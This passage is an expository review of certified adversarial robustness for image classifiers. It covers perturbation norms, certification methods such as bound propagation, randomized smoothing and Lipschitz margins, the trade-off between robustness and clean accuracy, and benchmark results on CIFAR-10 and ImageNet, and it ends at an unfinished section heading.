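# The Limits of Certified Adversarial Robustness: Lost Accuracy, Loose Bounds for Transformers and Computing Cost

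## What a robustness certificate proves and how its costs are measured

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change below a stated size to a particular input can alter the class a classifier predicts for it. Researchers began to look for such proofs because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies them. Methods that produce these proofs are called certified defences, and they have three main drawbacks. A network that can be certified usually makes more mistakes on ordinary data, the proofs often cover much smaller changes than the network can withstand, and certification requires extra computation.

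### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used numerical optimisation to look for the smallest change that would push an image into a wrong class, and on every network they studied, they found a barely visible change for every image they tried. In one set of examples on AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, the altered photographs looked the same as the originals, but the network labelled all of them ostriches. Random noise caused far fewer errors than adversarial changes. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 (on pixel values from 0 to 1) made the images hardly readable but left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

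To prove anything about "small" changes one needs a measure of size. A colour image is a list of numbers, three per pixel, which software usually rescales from the 0 to 255 of an ordinary image file to the range 0 to 1. If δ is the list of changes to those numbers, the two usual measures are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

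The l-infinity norm measures the largest change to any single number in the image, and the l2 norm measures the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. An l-infinity limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change every number by up to eight steps of 1/255 at once. An l2 limit caps the combined size of the changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows that an l2 radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one pixel by 255 steps, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25, or a thousand by 8.

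Most of the radii that recur in the literature are for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total.

| Norm and radius | What an attacker may do to a CIFAR-10 image |
|---|---|
| l-infinity, 2/255 | Move every number by up to 2 steps, less than 1% of the range |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | Move every number by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range, which shows as a faint grain at most |
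| l2, 36/255 (0.14) | Move one number by 36 steps, or all of them by about 0.65 of a step |
| l2, 0.5 | Move one number by half its range, or all of them by about 2.3 steps |
| l2, 1 | Move one number across its whole range, or all of them by about 4.6 steps |

Beyond some radius, it no longer makes sense to ask whether a classifier is robust. Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in *SoK*, their survey and benchmark of the field, that an l-infinity radius of 0.5 on handwritten digits lets an attacker turn any image into uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly.

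Radii in the l2 and l-infinity norms are not directly comparable. Changing every number of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a change with an l2 length of 1.74, well above every l2 radius in the table. An l2 certificate of radius r on an image with d numbers covers l-infinity changes only up to r/√d. For r = 1 on CIFAR-10, that limit is 4.6/255, and it is smaller for larger images.

### Attacked accuracy and certified accuracy

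Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly under every attack in a chosen set. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no change within that radius alters the prediction.

The best-known defence without a proof is adversarial training, in which an attack alters the inputs at each training step and the network learns from the altered versions. The attack only approximates the worst case. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training therefore minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, so the result supports no guarantee. Testers usually measure the network's robustness with AutoAttack, which *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes as an ensemble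 of four attack methods with no parameters to tune. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's collection has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and an accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. This result doesn't show whether another attack would lower the accuracy further, and stronger attacks broke many earlier defences after publication.

True robust accuracy, the share of inputs that are both right and safe from every permitted change, lies between the two measurements:

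$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{empirical robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{clean accuracy}.$$

Attacks give an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and proofs give a lower bound. When a method fails to certify an input, either an adversarial example exists or the method was too imprecise to prove that none does, and most methods cannot determine which.

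### Three ways to get a proof

Bound propagation encloses all the permitted inputs in a simple region and carries that region through the network layer by layer, for instance by tracking a lower and an upper limit for every unit. This produces a guaranteed range for each class score, and the proof succeeds if the correct class stays ahead throughout those ranges. Tighter enclosures take more computation. Li and colleagues report that a full linear-programming version needs several hours to several days for one image on a typical CIFAR-10 network, and its certified radii are still 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the exact ones. Complete verification finds the exact answer by splitting the problem into cases, one for each way the network's units can switch on or off, and the number of cases can grow exponentially. Li and colleagues report that, as of 2022, it could handle networks of about 100,000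 units within minutes if the networks had been trained for verification, and about 10,000 units otherwise.

In randomized smoothing, the defender adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the unmodified network on each copy, and returns the most common prediction. A small shift in the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a clear majority. The certified radius grows with the noise level and the size of the majority. Cohen and colleagues assume nothing about the network, which can be any size. The guarantee holds only with a stated probability, typically 99.9%, because the defender estimates the majority from a finite sample.

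Lipschitz-bounded networks limit how much the output can change when the input changes. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the smallest number such that moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most L times d. If the designer knows L and it is small, the class scores from a single ordinary run are enough to compute the certificate. The network needs layers that have such a constant, but standard self-attention, the core operation of the Transformer architecture behind language models, has none that holds over all inputs.

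### From a margin to a radius

The certificate for a Lipschitz-bounded network takes only a few lines to derive. Let F(x) be the list of class scores for input x, let y be the class with the highest score, and let the margin M be the gap between that score and the next highest. A change δ moves the list of scores by at most L‖δ‖₂. The prediction flips only if some other score catches up with the top one. The cheapest way to close a gap of M is to lower the top score by M/2 and raise its rival by M/2, and that moves the list of scores by

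$$\sqrt{(M/2)^2+(M/2)^2} = M/\sqrt{2}.$$

No shorter movement will do. The input must therefore move by at least M/√2 divided by L, and the prediction cannot change while

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{M}{L\sqrt{2}}.$$

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove the result in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Suppose the top two scores are 2.0 and 1.4 and L is 1. The margin is 0.6, so the radius is 0.6/1.414, or 0.42. For a CIFAR-10 image, this radius covers a change of 108 steps to one number, or of nearly two steps to all 3,072 numbers at once.

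The margin M can't be interpreted without L. Doubling the last layer's parameters doubles every score, which doubles both M and L and leaves the radius unchanged. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 but lost all of it within an l2 distance of about 0.07, while a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

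### Why multiplying the layers overestimates

L is unknown for a network that wasn't built for this purpose. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, prove that computing it exactly is NP-hard even with two layers, so no efficient general method is known. An upper bound is easier to compute. When one function feeds into another, the constant of the whole is at most the product of the constants of the parts, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector, and the common activation functions have constant 1, so multiplying the layers' spectral norms gives an upper bound on L.

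The product grows exponentially with depth. Ten layers of spectral norm 2 give 2¹⁰ = 1024, and with the same scores as before, the certified radius shrinks from 0.42 to 0.6/(1024 × 1.414), or 0.0004. The smallest change an ordinary image file can record, one step in one pixel value, has length 1/255, or 0.0039. The certificate is still valid, but it covers no other image that such a file can store. Tsuzuku and colleagues saw this problem in earlier work, where global Lipschitz bounds gave radii far below the spacing of pixel values even on small networks. For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds between 2.75 and 11 for the eight main layers, which multiply to about 790,000.

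The product of the layers' spectral norms equals the true constant only if each layer stretches most in exactly the direction of the previous layer's most stretched output. For example, one layer might double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the next might halve the first and double the second. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Five such pairs make ten layers with a product of 1024 and a true constant of 1. The true constant then gives a radius of 0.42, while the product gives 0.0004, and this factor of 1024 comes entirely from the method of proof. A loose bound is one that is correct but so far from the quantity it bounds that it has little or no use.

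Real networks fall in between. Scaman and Virmaux show that if the directions of greatest stretch in successive layers are random and all other stretching is negligible, each activation layer lowers the true constant relative to the product by a factor of about π. With five linear layers, the product is then nearly a hundred times too large. They call this the best case for improving on the product, since the layers of a trained network are not independent.

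A second source of slack is that a global constant has to hold everywhere, including at inputs unlike any real image, while the network's output may change much more slowly around the input in question, as the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated both effects on a small, ordinarily trained network. The computed bound was about 40 times their estimate of the true global constant. Using the local constant instead of the global one gained only a further 13%, and the smallest adversarial change an attack found was 1.8 times the radius the local constant would give. Together, these three ratios make the certified radius about 80 times smaller than that adversarial change. These are estimates, because the network may have steeper slopes than the ones they found, but nearly all the looseness in this network came from multiplying the layers'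 constants.

A large bound means only that this method has failed to prove robustness. It is not evidence of fragility, as Szegedy and colleagues noted when they published theirs.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate proves only that a prediction is stable. If a network mistakes a dog for a cat, a certificate for that photograph proves that the network will give the same wrong answer for every image within the certified radius. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, criticize the common description of this radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, because it assumes that the input is clean and correctly classified. The radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class. An image that an attacker has already pushed over a decision boundary can therefore also be certified, and the certificate doesn't show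 that the image was attacked. Their extreme case is a classifier that ignores its input and always returns one class with a confidence of 0.75. It certifies every possible input but has low accuracy.

They conclude that the absence of a certificate may be the only reliable, actionable information a certification method currently offers. They also warn that an attacker who can read the certified radii learns where not to search, and advise operators to show the radii only to people with trusted access. They respond to the argument that partial protection is still protection by saying that the word "guarantee" encourages users to drop other safeguards.

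The conclusion is a little too strong where the defender can limit the attacker. Suppose an attacker can move an image by at most 0.3 in l2, and an image arrives with a certified radius of 0.42. The original lies within 0.3 of it, so the network gives both the same class, and any attack failed to change the class. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the shared class may still be wrong. If the attacker can move the image by 0.8, the argument fails because the original may lie outside the certified radius. The certificate also gives no protection against an attacker who rotates the image or works in a norm it does not cover. The main objection applies in deployment, where nobody has the true labels, but not to certified accuracy on a benchmark, where the testers know the labels and count only correct answers.

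A program can also issue wrong certificates even when the theorem behind it is correct. The proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round. Brau and colleagues also point out that the usual routine for computing a spectral norm approaches it from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. They describe a formal check of one published certifier that found errors of this general kind. In one demonstration, the flawed code certified 98.42% of a handwritten-digit test set at an l2 radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius.

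### A baseline for each cost

Measuring lost accuracy requires an ordinarily trained model as a baseline, which robustness papers rarely give. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models with such baselines. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% clean accuracy, while the 98 models trained against l-infinity changes of 8/255 average 87.49%, a gap of 12 points. The gap is 7.6 points when the ordinary models have the same or a closely related architecture. The smaller gap is the better estimate of the accuracy lost to robust training itself, while the larger one is closer to what a user gives up by choosing a robust model over the best available. These figures don't cover certified models, which must be provably robust as well as withstand attacks, but their clean accuracy needs the same two comparisons.

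Looseness is measured against the true worst case, which is the smallest value that the gap between the right class and any rival takes within the radius. Finding this value exactly is the complete verification problem, which is NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU activation. Li and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the true radius. On large networks, researchers therefore have to bound the worst case from both sides, with attacks and certificates. For the same network and radius, the difference between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is the most that looseness can account for, since the attacks may have missed some adversarial examples.

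Two natural units for measuring computation are one ordinary training run and one forward pass, which is a single evaluation of the network on one input. The methods differ enormously in how much computation they need. Tsuzuku and colleagues found that tracking the Lipschitz bound during training takes about as much computation as adding one more example to each batch, and that the certificate afterwards adds almost none to the prediction. Randomized smoothing needs many forward passes for each input, even for the prediction alone, because that prediction is a vote. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) distinguishes certification-only computation, which leaves out the passes that produce the label, from end-to-end computation, which includes them. A speed-up in certification alone can look much smaller when measured end to end.

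Published figures seldom allow such comparisons. Cullen and colleagues complain that authors mention their hardware, sometimes give a total running time, and rarely compare different kinds of method. A raw count of passes through the network can also mislead. The passes in randomized smoothing are independent, so a defender can run them in parallel on any number of processors, each with just enough memory to hold the model. Interval methods may need only one pass, but that pass is slow and uses a lot of memory, which limits the size of network they can certify. Cullen and colleagues want authors to report resource requirements, computing time and achievable parallelism together. The closest existing example is VNN-COMP, an annual competition that runs verification programs in prescribed computing environments, but it leaves out both randomized smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks.

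## Why a required margin at the decision boundary can cost clean accuracy

Suppose that inputs are single numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Numbers from 0.45 to 0.55 belong to class B, and all others belong to class A. A classifier that follows these boundaries exactly has a clean accuracy of 100%. If an attacker can move any input by up to 0.1, this classifier withstands every such change only for inputs below 0.35 or above 0.65, so its robust accuracy is 70%. It fails on all of class B because the attacker can push any input in that narrow range out of it. A classifier that always answers A has 90% clean and robust accuracy, and no classifier has a higher robust accuracy at this radius. Answering B on even a tiny interval around 0.5 lowers robust accuracy to about 80%, because the attacker can move any A input within 0.1 of that interval into it.

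The conflict arises because the true label changes within the radius. An attacker who moves an input from 0.44 to 0.46 has turned an A into a genuine B, but the answer B still counts as an error in robust accuracy. For a radius ε of up to 0.025, the exact classifier has the highest possible robust accuracy, 1 − 4ε, because it loses a strip of width ε on each side of its two boundaries. This maximum is below 100%, but a classifier can reach it without losing any clean accuracy. Above 0.025, always answering A gives the highest robust accuracy, so the designer has to choose between the two measures.

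If we next remove all inputs between 0.24 and 0.45 and between 0.55 and 0.76, the classes are 0.21 apart, more than twice the radius. Thresholds halfway across the gaps, at 0.345 and 0.655, are at least 0.105 from every input and give 100% on both measures, so the two no longer conflict. Thresholds at 0.44 and 0.56 also give 100% clean accuracy, but they leave all of class B vulnerable. Training for clean accuracy alone is therefore not guaranteed to produce a robust classifier, even when one exists that is also fully accurate.

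### A conflict that more data cannot remove

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem where the trade-off provably persists even with unlimited data. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. A single weak feature barely helps predict y, but the average of all d has a standard deviation of 1/√d. If η = 3/√d, which is 0.03 for 10,000 weak features, the sign of the average matches y more than 99% of the time.

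An attacker who can move every feature by 2η, here 0.06, can shift the mean of the weak features from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then look exactly like those of the other class, and a classifier that relies on them is right less than 1% of the time. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 hardly affects it, and a classifier that uses it alone is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

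Combining the features doesn't avoid the conflict. Consider inputs whose strong feature is −1 while their weak features point to +1. Clean inputs like this come mostly from class +1, in the 5% of cases where the strong feature is wrong. Attacked inputs like this come from class −1, in the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right. The classifier can't tell them apart, so each point of clean accuracy it gains by answering +1 costs 0.95/0.05, or 19, points of robust accuracy. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

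$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

For p = 0.95, a clean accuracy of 96% allows a robust accuracy of at most 76%, and 99% allows at most 19%.

Tsipras and colleagues observed a similar pattern on image benchmarks. With few training images, adversarial training could raise clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. With more images, the adversarially trained networks had lower clean accuracy than the ordinary ones. This agrees with their theorem, but it doesn't prove that image classes overlap as the classes in their problem do.

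### A limit computed from overlapping classes

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, tried to calculate the highest robust accuracy possible on real data. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on a problem. It is above zero when the same input can belong to more than one class, as with a blurred photograph that could show a cat or the back of a dog. Zhang and Sun argue that requiring robustness has the same effect as spreading each input's label evenly over all the points within the radius. They prove that this operation, a convolution, never lowers the Bayes error.

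In the original one-dimensional problem, the spreading leaves class B no more likely than class A at any point. The best classifier therefore always answers A and is wrong 10% of the time, so the limit on robust accuracy is 90%, which is correct. Zhang and Sun also use a stricter definition, which requires the classifier to give the true label of every real input within the radius. That lowers the limit to 70%, because no classifier can do this where the labels change.

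"Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors" calculates that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, under the usual definition, cannot exceed 67.49% at an l-infinity radius of 2/255. The best published result rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, and the paper's own network reached 60.12%. If the limit is right, certified training could improve on the 2023 result by less than five percentage points at this radius.

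The calculation requires each class's probability density over all possible images. Nobody knows these densities, so Zhang and Sun estimated them with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every sample and adds the bumps together. The estimate therefore assigns some probability to images that nobody has collected, which make up almost all possible images in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

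The limit also applies to a strict form of robustness, in which one misclassified point within the radius counts as failure. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) examines a weaker requirement, that the prediction hold with high probability over the permitted changes. The unavoidable error is then at least the Bayes error for strict robustness within a much smaller radius, so the same overlap between classes imposes a milder limit.

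### How far apart image classes are

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The datasets included SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and a subset of ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs. The attacker can't turn one class into another if this distance is more than twice the radius.

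| Dataset | Usual radius | Twice the radius | Smallest distance within training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

On CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes differs by 54/255 in at least one pixel value, while the usual attacker can change each value by at most 8/255. The figures for SVHN and ImageNet leave out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images.

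Yang and colleagues proved that when classes are separated, there is always a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and robust. It measures the distance from the input to each class and picks the nearest. If the classes are at least 2r apart, an unmodified input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A change of size r leaves the input at most r from its own class and at least r from the others, so no other class becomes nearer than the correct one.

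These measurements undermine the figure of 67.49%. Zhang and Sun's formula spreads the classes by the radius twice, once to find the new labels and again to find the inputs too close to a boundary. This is too pessimistic when the classes are between two and four radii apart. For the separated version of the one-dimensional problem, the formula gives a limit of about 86%, although the halfway thresholds reach 100%. On CIFAR-10, double spreading makes two images overlap only if they are within eight steps of each other, and the closest pair is 54 steps apart. Applied to the training images themselves, the formula would therefore give a limit of 100%. The predicted loss of 32.5 points comes from the density estimate's assumptions about the space between the images.

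Attack results also make the limit doubtful. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's collection keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, four times Zhang and Sun's radius. For their limit to hold, AutoAttack at 8/255 would have to miss adversarial examples that exist within 2/255 for at least 7.8% of the test images. That is possible in principle, but it would be a serious failure of the attack.

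Zhang and Sun dispute that real classes are well separated, pointing out that photography and compression destroy information and that human annotators disagreed about the labels of more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they re-examined. Some images are ambiguous, but the benchmark scores each image against one fixed label, and the best ordinary network matches 99.5% of those labels. Zhang and Sun estimate a Bayes error of 3.1% to 5.2% for their two image datasets, several times that network's 0.5% error rate.

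However, separation in a finite sample doesn't prove that the underlying classes are separated. In a sample of 50,000 examples from the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, with 10,000 weak features, any two examples from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, over 60 times the attacker's 0.06. The classes overlap, but random noise across so many features keeps the sampled examples far apart. By Yang and colleagues' measurement, these classes would therefore also appear widely separated, and a nearest-class classifier could label the whole sample robustly by memorising it. No classifier could do the same on new examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns every input that could occur, while their measurements cover only the images in the datasets.

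So the measurements remove one argument that robustness must reduce accuracy, but they don't prove that it needn't. Human vision is better evidence that an image classifier can be both robust and accurate, and *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) cites it as a working example. Tsipras and colleagues had already pointed out that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. If so, a robust classifier might match human accuracy and still be less accurate than the best ordinary network.

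### A Lipschitz limit does not restrict the decision boundary

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) shows that networks built for certification can draw the boundaries that accuracy requires, even when they are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that their Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Dividing the scores of any network with a Lipschitz constant L by L gives a 1-Lipschitz function. The highest score still belongs to the same class at every input, so clean accuracy and true robustness are unchanged. Béthune and colleagues also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which requires an extremely complicated boundary.

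This rescaling doesn't make the certificates any larger. Large certificates require a score that changes as steeply as the constraint allows. In a two-class problem, the best choice is the signed distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. In the separated one-dimensional problem, its absolute value is the distance to the nearest threshold, which is at least 0.105 for every input. A Lipschitz certificate therefore covers the whole radius of 0.1, and the certified radius equals the exact distance to the nearest change of class.

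Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, draw on Leino's proof that such a function exists for any classes separated by more than twice the radius. So in principle, a robust classifier can be certified with little computation and lose no accuracy on separated data. They also object to Tsipras and colleagues' problem because its natural inputs can be arbitrarily close together yet have different labels. In their view, a robust classifier makes sense only if the true labels are also robust. But they concede that a trade-off always exists without separation, and that their result doesn't make the ideal function easy to learn. A piecewise-linear network needs more capacity to approximate that function than to represent a boundary that is robust but hard to certify.

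The loss function can bring the trade-off back even when the architecture permits both goals. Béthune and colleagues examine cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which for two classes is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-\tau y f(x)}\right),$$

where f(x) is the score, y is the label (+1 or −1), and τ is a number called the temperature. An ordinary network can reduce this loss by making its scores larger, but a 1-Lipschitz network can do so only by moving its boundary away from the data. Suppose that τ is 1 and an input has a correct score of 0.5, which already certifies a radius of 0.5. The loss is still 0.47, compared with 0.69 for a score of zero. Training therefore keeps pushing for wider margins on such inputs, even if it has to misclassify others near the boundary. With τ = 100, the loss for the same input is practically zero, and the remaining errors dominate the training.

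Raising τ therefore favours accuracy, and lowering it favours wide margins. Béthune and colleagues prove that when τ is extremely low, the optimal classifier can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 50%, even for classes that don't overlap. With a well-chosen τ, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert built an architecture that reaches 93.2% clean accuracy when trained with one loss and 61.7% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 36/255 when trained with another. Nobody has yet trained the same layers to achieve both goals fully.

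### Robust classifiers can be harder to learn

Prach and Lampert offer an explanation that applies even when the classes don't overlap. In their constructed problem, every input has d − 1 coordinates equal to 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination. The sign of one further coordinate also gives the label, but that coordinate is so small that an attacker can erase it. An accurate classifier needs only this small coordinate. A robust classifier also exists, because inputs with different labels differ by 2 in at least one of the other coordinates. But finding it requires learning the label of each combination separately.

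The amount of data this takes grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. With 50,000 training examples, Prach and Lampert's theorem already applies at 23 coordinates. The examples then cover at most 1.2% of the roughly 4.2 million combinations. On the rest, the learner can only guess once the attacker has erased the small coordinate, so its average robust accuracy stays below 51%. This problem passes Yang and colleagues' separation test, but training still produces either an accurate classifier or one close to chance.

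CIFAR-10 has some of the same structure. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. When they removed the 512 directions with the most variation, only about 2% of the total variance remained, but an ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy. The last 1,024 directions contain only 0.02% of the variance, yet a network using them reached 39% accuracy, compared with 10% expected by chance. A small change can erase such faint signals, so a robust network can't use them. When they kept the 16 strongest directions and the faint ones but removed those in between, ordinary training reached 86% accuracy, while robust training reached only 35% robust accuracy.

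Robust networks can nevertheless fit their training data. One of Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz networks reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images at an l2 radius of 1, but did much worse on test images. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap with adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 93% of attacked training images but 44% of attacked test images, and its clean accuracy was 99.8% on training images and 83.5% on test images.

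Better regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its training data, recovers some of the lost clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random units during training, to TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in prediction within the radius. In one SVHN setting, clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack rose from 54.4% to 62.4%. Because both improved, the original network had not reached a limit set by the data. More training images also help, but clean accuracy remains below that of ordinary networks.

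### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Model size may impose a separate cost. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied functions that fit n training examples with d numbers each. Roughly n parameters are enough to fit the labels, but a smooth fit needs about nd. If p is the number of parameters, then any function that fits the training data more closely than the noise in the labels should allow has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

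$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise and the closeness of the fit.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes a smooth function's output close to its average for nearly all inputs. A function with Lipschitz constant L therefore seldom produces two very different labels, and the chance that one fixed function fits n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithmic factors, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². If L is constant, the model needs about nd parameters.

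Bubeck and Sellke call their application of this to real images highly speculative. Images vary in far fewer independent ways than their pixel count suggests, so they replace d with a smaller effective dimension. They predict that a robust network for MNIST needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments they cite, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, they predict 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robustly trained networks of the time.

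The prediction depends strongly on the theorem's assumptions, which include isoperimetry, noisy labels and parameters of moderate size. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that about n parameters may be enough for general distributions. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites a lower bound of order n^(1/d) on the Lipschitz constant for arbitrary distributions. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so this bound hardly constrains the network.

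Fitting the training data smoothly also doesn't ensure robust accuracy on new data, a connection that Bubeck and Sellke left open. More and colleagues prove that fitting noisy labels too closely forces a gap between training and test performance. If σ² is the variance of the label noise, R is the squared error on clean training data, and ρ is the radius, the robust test error exceeds the robust training error by at least

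$$\sigma^2 - \left(\sqrt{R} + L\rho\right)^2 .$$

If σ² = 0.04, Lρ = 0.1 and the fit is perfect, the gap is at least 0.03. Noisy labels remain unpredictable even if extra parameters make a smooth fit possible.

### The accuracy gap in trained models

Bunzel's VanillaBench, published in July 2026, measures how much clean accuracy 186 adversarially trained models lose on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and in three other settings. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images, but CIFAR-100 has 100 classes. ImageNet has 1,000. The gaps in the table below are mean differences in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

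| Benchmark and radius | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to matched architecture | Gap with exact matches only | Most robust model, clean / attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 93.6% / 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 95.5% / 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 75.1% / 44.8% |
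| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 78.8% / 62.1% |

The mean gap to the best ordinary model ranges from 7.7 to 29.5 points, and the gap to architecture-matched models from 3.5 to 17.5. The matches are imperfect because, for 94 models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary model with the same architecture and used a related one instead. For example, he compared WideResNet-70-16, a very large network, with the smaller WideResNet-40-8. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models under l-infinity attacks also used additional training data, which may make the accuracy lost to robust training look smaller than it is.

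The gap has narrowed on CIFAR-10, where the average clean accuracy of new l-infinity models rose from 87.1% in 2018 to 91.4% in 2024. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, comes closest to the best ordinary model on that benchmark, trailing it by 4.3 points. Two of the 186 models exceed their matched baselines by about 0.4 points each.

The much larger loss on CIFAR-100 doesn't settle the theoretical dispute. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so a shortage of data could explain the loss. CIFAR-100's finer categories may also lie closer together.

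Because the models in VanillaBench are not certified, the gap estimates what empirical robustness costs in clean accuracy before anyone asks for a proof.

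## Interval bound training on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet

Certified training lowers clean accuracy much more than adversarial training does. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained the same seven-layer convolutional network, CNN7, with ordinary, adversarial and certified training. Certified training minimises a loss that includes a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. All perturbation radii are measured in the l-infinity norm. Tiny ImageNet, the hardest of their datasets, consists of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes.

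| Benchmark and radius | Ordinary training: clean | Adversarial training: clean / attacked | Best certified training: clean / attacked / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 89.18% / 72.42% | 78.82% / 67.69% / 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.95% / 42.48% | 54.28% / 36.02% / 35.41% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.79% / 33.16% | 35.97% / 28.49% / 27.73% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points, and certified training lowers it by another 10.4. At 8/255, the two losses are 12.3 and 24.7 points. The certified networks also have lower accuracy under attack in all three settings, so the extra loss of clean accuracy brings no measurable gain in robustness. On handwritten digits at a radius of 0.1, certified training lowers clean accuracy by less than half a point.

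### Passing a box through the network

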